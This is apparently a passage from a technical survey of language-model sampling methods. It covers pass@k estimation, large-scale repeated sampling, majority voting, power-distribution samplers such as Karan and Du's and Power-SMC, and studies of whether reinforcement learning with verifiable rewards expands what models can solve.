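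Watermarking may be another motive, though Anthropic doesn't cite it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from several older models may not reliably carry the company's hidden watermark when users change the sampling settings.

The forum post lists uses of sampling settings that instructions may not replace. Researchers need known settings to repeat an experiment, and safety testers want to see how a model behaves at different temperatures. Developers who wanted more variety may have lost less than it seems, because most answers in Jiang and colleagues' test were very similar even with min-p at a temperature of 2. The settings were more effective at reducing variety, which some developers wanted for uses such as customer service.

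Users of closed models can still get different outputs by sending the same request many times, because the default settings sample at random. Gemini users have to send separate requests, since Google no longer supports several candidates per request. Users can also ask for several answers in one prompt or vary the material in each prompt. When Fortier and colleagues gave base models examples about nature, the models' metaphors shifted towards images such as mist, seeds and fog. Some older closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept custom sampling settings. Users of models with downloadable weights can choose any decoding rule and any opening words, and if the developer has also released the base version, they can combine it with the post-trained one.

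## Drawing many texts and sampling whole texts by probability, 2024 to 2026

When a model answers the same problem many times, one of the answers may be right even if most are wrong. Many researchers therefore draw a large number of texts and look for a correct one. Since 2025, others have used the extra computation to produce a single text that is more probable as a whole.

### Estimating pass@k

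If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Since q is unknown, researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most later work uses. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

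Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. The 10 samples can form 252 groups of five, and 56 of those groups contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 0.67. That shortcut is too low on average, because an overestimate of q raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

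The best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A low temperature makes each attempt more reliable, but it also makes the attempts more alike, so later ones are less likely to succeed where the first failed.

### How coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Gemma-2B's coverage on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 0.27% to 57%. None of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

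Coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of samples. On a single problem, most of the increase comes when the number of samples is within a factor of ten of 1/q. A benchmark contains problems with very different values of q, so each tenfold increase makes another group of them likely to be solved.

Some of the mathematics results may be due to luck, because the test checks only the final answer and a weak model can guess a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. They did not check Pythia's solutions in this way.

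Guessing is harder on SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix faults in real software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults with five attempts each, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt each, for $51.

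The same pattern appears with newer models and harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of 120 AIME problems with one sample and 30% with 16.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is useful only if something can recognize a correct answer. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, and tests often can for a program. Without a checker, the usual method is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer.

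In a vote among many samples, a correct answer with a probability of 0.3 wins if no wrong answer has more than 0.1, but it loses if one wrong answer has 0.35. More samples then make the wrong result more certain. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) also warns that repeated samples can settle on a stable but incorrect consensus even when pass@k is high. With a perfect checker, one correct sample is enough. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01, 300 draws include it 95% of the time, though it would almost never win a vote.

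Brown and colleagues measured the difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried majority voting, a reward model that scored each solution, and a combination of the two. The largest improvement among these over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

When correct answers are rare, an imperfect checker can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is correct and a test wrongly passes 1% of the others. A thousand draws then yield about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass, and drawing more does not improve the ratio. Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. In the programming set, solutions listed as correct failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems.

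Another way to choose among samples is to use the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Using the tests to choose solved 77.5%. Choosing by total log-probability instead of the average could be slightly worse than picking at random, probably because the total favours short programs, just as it favours short translations in beam search.

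### Listing branches instead of redrawing them

Independent samples often repeat one another. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, found that between 11% and 17% of the tokens in sampled programs merely repeated the beginning of an earlier sample. Their method, Distinct Leaf Enumeration, never writes the same text twice:

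1. Write a complete text with greedy decoding. At each step, note any other tokens that the truncation rule would have allowed.
2. Among all the alternatives not yet tried, find the one for which the prefix and the alternative token together have the highest probability.
3. Keep the text up to that point, add the alternative token and finish the text greedily.
4. Return to step 2 until there are k texts or no alternatives remain.

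On the toy tree, without truncation, the method first writes A1. The untried alternatives are B (0.4), A2 (0.15), and A3 and A4 (0.12 each). The method takes B and finishes with B1, then takes A2. These three texts have 72% of the total probability. Three random draws would cover 51% on average, because they often repeat B1 or A1. If the method ran long enough, it would list every text reachable under the truncation rule and no others.

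Different branches can soon return to the same wording, so the program abandons a branch once it repeats ten tokens in a row from an earlier branch. More than 85% of the abandoned branches would have given the same final answer. The program also saves work by reusing the beginnings that branches share.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with eight texts per problem:

| Method | GSM8K, majority vote | HumanEval, pass@8 |
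|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.9% | 32.9% |
| Sampling with top-p and top-k | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Distinct Leaf Enumeration | 44.4% | 51.2% |

The lead over truncated sampling is 5 to 6 points, but it shrinks to about 3 when sampling uses a lower temperature. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from finishing each text greedily, which suits a weak model, rather than from avoiding repeats. The method also returns each text only once, so how often a text appears no longer reflects its probability, and a vote counts an improbable solution as much as a probable one.

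### The power distribution

Drawing many texts leaves the model's distribution as it is. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead drew a single text from a sharper distribution, the power distribution. It raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales once:

π(text) = P(text)^α / Σ P(text′)^α

The sum runs over all possible texts. When α = 1, this is the model's own distribution. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the most probable text.

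A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, and the results differ. On the toy tree, a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to α = 2:

| Text | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| B2 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

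The power distribution squares the probability of each whole text. B1's square is 0.1296 and the six squares add up to 0.2266, so B1's new probability is 0.1296 / 0.2266, or 0.57. Temperature squares the token probabilities at each step instead. B comes first with probability 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.31, and B1 then follows with probability 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99, which gives a product of 0.30. B1, the most probable text, started at 0.36, so sharpening the token probabilities makes it less likely, while sharpening the text probabilities makes it more likely.

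This is because temperature weights each token regardless of what follows it. Here the weights are the squared probabilities of A and B, 0.36 and 0.16. The power distribution multiplies these by the sum of the squared probabilities of the continuations. That sum is 0.265 after A, where four continuations share the probability, and 0.82 after B, where one has nearly all of it. The products are 0.095 for A and 0.131 for B, so B becomes the more likely first token. In general, the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few highly probable texts over tokens that lead to many improbable ones. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where an early choice can commit the model to an approach that fails.

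But the power distribution weights each text separately, even when several texts give the same answer. Suppose again that the right answer has three wordings with a probability of 0.2 each and a wrong answer has one wording with a probability of 0.4. Plain sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time. With α = 2, the wrong answer has a weight of 0.16 and the three right wordings have a combined weight of 0.12, so sampling gives the right answer only 43% of the time. With α = 4, this falls to 16%. A majority vote over many plain samples would choose the right answer.

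### Karan and Du's algorithm

No program can add up the powers of all possible texts. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which only has to compare two texts at a time:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Propose a new ending by rewriting everything from that position to the end of the current block, again at a temperature of 1/α.
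4. Accept the new ending with the probability given below. Otherwise, keep the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then add another block and continue until the text is finished.

The probability of accepting is the smaller of 1 and

[P(new) / P(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new)

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that ending. The first factor favours the more probable text. The second corrects for the fact that rewriting already produces some endings more often than others.

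Suppose, for simplicity, that the program rewrites an entire toy-tree text with plain sampling and that α = 2. The acceptance formula then reduces to P(new) / P(old). The program always accepts a change from A1 to B1 but accepts the reverse change only 58% of the time (0.21/0.36). It proposes B1 about 1.7 times as often as A1, and it is also about 1.7 times as likely to accept a change from A1 to B1 as the reverse. In the long run, B1 is therefore 2.9 times as likely as A1, which matches the ratio of their squared probabilities.

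With enough repetitions, the method samples from the power distribution, but nobody knows how many are enough for a real text. Because of the rewrites, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens, and this factor grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Karan and Du tested α = 4 on three models with 500 problems from MATH (MATH500), HumanEval and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using versions of the same models that had trained on MATH problems:

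| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
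| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics without any training and outperformed it on programming. But much of the improvement over plain sampling comes from the low temperature alone, and power sampling added between 1.5 and 14.7 points beyond that. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because training on mathematics made the Phi model worse at programming.

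Power sampling preserved variety better than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k rose with k until it matched the base model's, while GRPO's levelled off at a lower value.

### Faster versions

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repeated rewriting with generating 64 texts in parallel. The program samples each text at a temperature of 1/α and gives it a weight. At every step, it multiplies that weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the program copies them, drops those with little weight and resets the weights. At the end, it picks one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

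On the toy tree with α = 2, 69% of the texts start with A and 31% with B. The next step multiplies the weight of each text starting with A by 0.265 and each text starting with B by 0.82. The texts starting with B then have 58% of the total weight, exactly their share in the power distribution.

With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this method scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as plain sampling. Karan and Du's algorithm scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long as plain sampling. The new method still writes 64 texts, but a graphics processor can handle them at the same time. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, since the same model with plain sampling got 64% on HumanEval in these tests and 33% in the earlier ones.

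Other versions keep the rewriting but choose the starting point more carefully. If a 1,000-token proof commits to a strategy at its tenth token, a random starting point comes early enough to change the strategy only 1% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, mostly rewrite from positions where the entropy has just jumped, since these are more likely to be forking tokens. They tested this by sampling 16 new endings from each of several positions. Endings from the largest jumps gave about 10 different final answers and endings from the smallest gave about 7.5, so entropy is a useful but rough guide.

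With five models and four tests, the new rule beat random starting points in all 20 comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.9 points and typically by about one. Zhou and colleagues also proved that the number of rewrites the rule needs grows with the number of decisions in a text, not with the text's length. The proof assumes an idealized tree in which entropy jumps at every real decision and nowhere else.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save more time by not rewriting any block in which the model was never very uncertain. In the other blocks, their method starts each rewrite just before an uncertain token and proposes five endings at once. The method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original algorithm in the same software. Its accuracy was best or tied for best in 5 of 9 comparisons, though these figures use the best of four settings for each test. The method leaves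 out part of the acceptance formula, so it samples from the power distribution only approximately.

The right exponent is uncertain too. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried values from 1 to 16 and measured how much worse each fixed value performed than the best one.

### Training a model to match the power distribution

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, asked whether these methods work because they sample from the power distribution. They showed that the faster samplers don't get very close to it. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 texts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight texts still counted. By the end, the texts had only six different beginnings among them. Changing α from 1.5 to 4 should have greatly changed how probable the outputs were, but it had little effect. The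 original algorithm had a similar problem at high α, where it accepted almost only more probable endings and then got stuck.

They next tried simpler ways of finding probable texts. One, best-of-N, draws several texts at a temperature of 0.25 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another generates 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. This is close to beam search, but with random draws and longer steps.

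To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. As with preference training, the best solution has the form P_old(text) × exp(r / β). If the reward r is β(α − 1) log P_old(text), this equals P_old(text)^α, so rewarding a model for writing texts that its original version considered probable leads to the power distribution. No correct answers are necessary. The scores with α = 4 were:

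| Model | Test | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Best-of-N | 16 texts with copying | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | MATH500 | 63.1% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 70.0% | failed |
| | GPQA | 31.4% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 29.7% | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| | GPQA | 35.1% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 32.6% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
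| | GPQA | 29.4% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 26.5% | 29.2% |

The trained model did best with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but with Phi it scored below Power-SMC on mathematics and no better than sampling at a low temperature on science. The base model ended up giving answers that were far too short. Short texts tend to be more probable, as the empty translations showed, so a model that closely matches the power distribution is biased toward them. The samplers avoided this bias because they matched the distribution less closely.

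Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling works by selecting probable texts, and that the exact distribution matters little. The mathematics scores support this, since simple copying came within about a point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA, however, copying did worse than a low temperature every time, so picking probable beginnings can also do harm. In the training experiment, the researchers could see that a model was getting closer to the power distribution, but they couldn't measure how far away it still was because they didn't know the distribution's rescaling constant.

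In other comparisons, the samplers outperform best-of-N more clearly. Zhou and colleagues allowed best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own method, but best-of-N still scored lower in five of six tests at a low temperature and in all six with standard sampling. On MATH500, Azizi and colleagues reported 71.5% for Power-SMC and 67.0% for the best of 64 texts, a gap similar to the one in the table. The samplers may do better because they choose among partial texts, which lets them drop weak beginnings early and spend more computation on promising ones.

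Probable texts also include repetition loops. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the original algorithm raised the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME answers ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. It did little or no better than greedy decoding.

Milder sharpening may be more useful to someone who can check many answers. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with α = 1.5, its pass@k on MATH500 rose above the original model's at large k, but higher values of α lowered it. Mild sharpening seems to make some rare correct solutions common enough to appear, while stronger sharpening concentrates the samples on the same few texts.

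## Whether reinforcement learning reaches new outputs, 2025 to 2026

Unlike power sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could in principle teach a model solutions that it would practically never have written before. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether it does this or mainly makes existing solutions more frequent.

### How training on checked answers works

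This kind of training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. GRPO repeats these steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
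4. Adjust the network so that answers with a positive result become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Before the division, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight fail, every result is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a problem that the model solves with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both kinds of answer is

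1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q⁸

This is 99% at q = 0.5, 57% at 0.1, 8% at 0.01 and 0.08% at 0.0001.

Every correct solution already has some probability, so training can only make it likely enough to be sampled in practice. In theory, if training includes the same penalty as preference training, with β = 0.1, the ideal result multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), or about 22,000. That would raise a success rate of one in a million to about 2%, and the success rate would not fall on any problem. In practice, the model learns only from the answers it samples during training, and at one in a million it would almost never sample a correct one. Training also adjusts one network for all problems, so a change that helps with one can hurt with another.

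### Base models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. In mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six problem sets, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at larger k. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and questions about images.

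They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

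Coverage of the new problems fell as training went on, but by less than a percentage point after 150 steps. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems at k = 256. Three of them scored slightly above the base model, and all five beat it on MATH500. So coverage does narrow in long runs, but the paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k is too strong.

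The lists of solved problems are better evidence for the paper's main claim. On the 2024 AIME contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

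Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without any working, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, five of the base model's six successes included a sound solution, compared with four of six for the trained model, so luck explains some of the successes, about equally for both models.

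The decoding rule may account for part of the loss. Both models used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, so wherever training raises the top token's probability above 0.95, any solution that needs a different token at that position can't be sampled. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

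### Questions gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the starting and trained models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever answered it correctly, and as lost if only the starting model did. For the models below, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and between 1,024 and 16,384 to each question in logic, science, programming and other subjects.

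| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in n draws on average, it has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in n draws, so two identical models would disagree on nearly half of such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses outnumber gains in every row. A fairer comparison also accounts for how many questions were left to gain. ProRL's starting model had already solved three quarters of the questions. Version 2 lost 6.8%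 of those and gained 5.7% of the rest, so the rates are much closer than the counts of 175 lost and 48 gained.

The size of the change in pass@1 is a poor guide to the change in coverage. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt and its starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024 attempts.

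Training a model to imitate worked solutions can raise its score over many attempts, even where reinforcement learning on the same problems lowers it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately by each method and tested the results on the Minerva benchmark. With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained model scored 40.8% and the imitation-trained model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-trained model 55.2%.

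### Longer training and rarer successes

ProRL was an attempt to go beyond the starting model. It trains for an unusually long time and repeatedly resets the penalty's reference model, so that the penalty doesn't hold the trained model to its original distribution. Its developers reported that this expands what a model can solve. The counts above partly support this, since ProRL kept a lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried, but it lost ground elsewhere.

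*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of q, the model's success rate on each problem. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximize the average of log q, which gives each problem a weight of 1/q. It approximates this by dividing each result by the group's average reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups of 16, a problem with q = 0.01 then counts about 14 times as much as under the ordinary goal, and one with q = 0.99 counts about the same. The formula for GRPO in large groups gives both problems the same weight, about 10. The paper suggests that the extra weight GRPO gives to problems the model has nearly mastered contributes to the narrowing, but leaves a detailed test for later work.

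Its main experiment trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one attempt. At large k, it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not necessarily cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. MaxRL makes better use of rare solutions, but it still learns nothing from a group of samples without a correct answer, so it has no way to find solutions the model never samples.

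### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games written out as text. A typical puzzle has a locked chest, a key and a hammer. The key opens the chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. By editing the training games, the researchers could control how rare this switch from key to hammer was before reinforcement learning began.

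Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules in the test, 138 for none, and 19 for only some. The best predictor was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch when about 10 such groups were expected, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80.

The number of attempts mattered less than how they were grouped. With 102,400 attempts per run, nine of ten runs learned the switch when each problem got 4 attempts, but only one of ten did when each got 256. At 256 attempts per problem, a run covered only 400 problems. The lock had changed in about 5% of them, so switching could succeed on only about 20.

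When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut the model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. Reinforcement learning can lose a solution in this way. But with four to eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, so the earlier failures at that level came from too little training rather than a limit of the method.

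Success on one problem can also help with others. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failure. The 35-group figure applies only to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many groups, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

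### Formulas a model almost never uses

A similar pattern appears in larger models. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems where a familiar physics formula no longer holds. For example, a linear formula for the warming effect of added carbon dioxide is roughly right for a small rise, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

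They tested 70 such cases, sampling each model 1,280 times per case before training. Qwen3-8B never got 14 of the cases right, and Qwen3.5-9B never got 5 right. Reinforcement learning fixed 3 of these 19. Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 cases it had solved in fewer than 0.5% of samples, and all 10 of those it had solved in more than 10%. More training on eight of the unlearned cases fixed none of them, and seven earned no reward in about 8,500 further answers each.

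The rare correct answers were often right by accident. When the researchers changed the numbers in a problem and reran the calculation from a rare correct answer, the result was right only about half the time. In the other cases, a wrong formula had happened to give the right result for the original numbers. Pass@k counts such an answer as a solution, and training rewards it like any other.

Ran and colleagues found that a few worked examples could help Qwen3-8B learn cases that reinforcement learning had failed to teach it. They took 17 such cases, which the model had rarely solved, and randomly chose how many examples to show it before another round of training. The model learned the case in 16 of 26 trials with one to four examples and in none of the 8 trials without examples. After a single example, accuracy was only 3.3%, but those first successes were enough for reinforcement learning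 to raise it to 55.0%.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits further complicate the comparison. A model that stops too late gets no credit, even if it was about to give the right answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from others in 20 pairs of released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a reasoning model and the version that came out of further reinforcement learning. The paper divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

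- **Finishing:** the trained model completes more answers within the limit.
- **Reliability:** it is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** it solves problems on which the starting model finished eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the reverse.

Leaving aside whether training reaches new outputs, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24 points gained, 18 come from finishing more answers (0.3 × 0.6) and 6 from getting a larger share of finished answers right (0.6 × 0.1).

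With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes, some of which were losses. The trained models lost much of their advantage when the starting models were allowed more tokens. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. In the sixteen pairs where training used limits that the starting model seldom hit, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics problems and finishing added 0.2.

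Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight wrong answers are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail all eight attempts one time in twenty. Yang therefore checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang first drew 56 more samples per problem from the starting model, which solved 87. When both models answered the rest again, 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone. In another 9, the models' answers differed only in form, which left 3 that only the trained model had solved. Reading the answers to the other 23 problems confirmed 2 more, for a total of 5 out of 144.

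Under this strict definition of reach, one unfinished answer from the starting model disqualifies a problem. Counting such problems as unsolved would raise the figure for ProRL version 2 to 6.7 points at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. In all 20 pairs, the starting model had already learned to reason at length, mostly from a stronger model's solutions, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model in this way, unlike reinforcement learning, raised a base model's pass@k at every k.

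### Borrowing a few of the trained model's decisions

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, a sharper sampling rule might do the same without training. Karan and Du's results suggested this, since their power sampler came close to GRPO on mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared the two on newer models. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after GRPO. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training, and on AIME it brought no consistent gain. The results differ partly because Karan and Du measured from plain sampling, while this comparison's baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution.

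The researchers then let the base model write almost everything. At each step, they compared the two models' most probable tokens. If these differed, the text got the trained model's token, and otherwise the base model sampled one. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. The results on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers each, were:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
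| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The later choices mattered more. Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model much worse, so these choices were not simply a habit of stopping to reflect. In successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording.

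The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. In a larger run with up to 256 attempts, the base and trained models both solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. A low pass@k after training therefore doesn't mean the trained model's choices are useless for hard problems, since they helped more when the base model wrote the rest. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove training created solutions the base model lacked. The borrowed token may have been the base model's close second choice.

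### Whether the results apply to leading models

The largest trained model in these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Repeating the tests on a leading closed model would require the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release.

The evidence that reach grows with model size is weak, and Yang leaves the question open. Four of the five largest pairs in Yang's study had more reach on physics than any smaller pair, but their reach was only 0.9 to 1.3 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, using a judge that was more lenient about answer formats cut the figure from 1.3 to 0.4.

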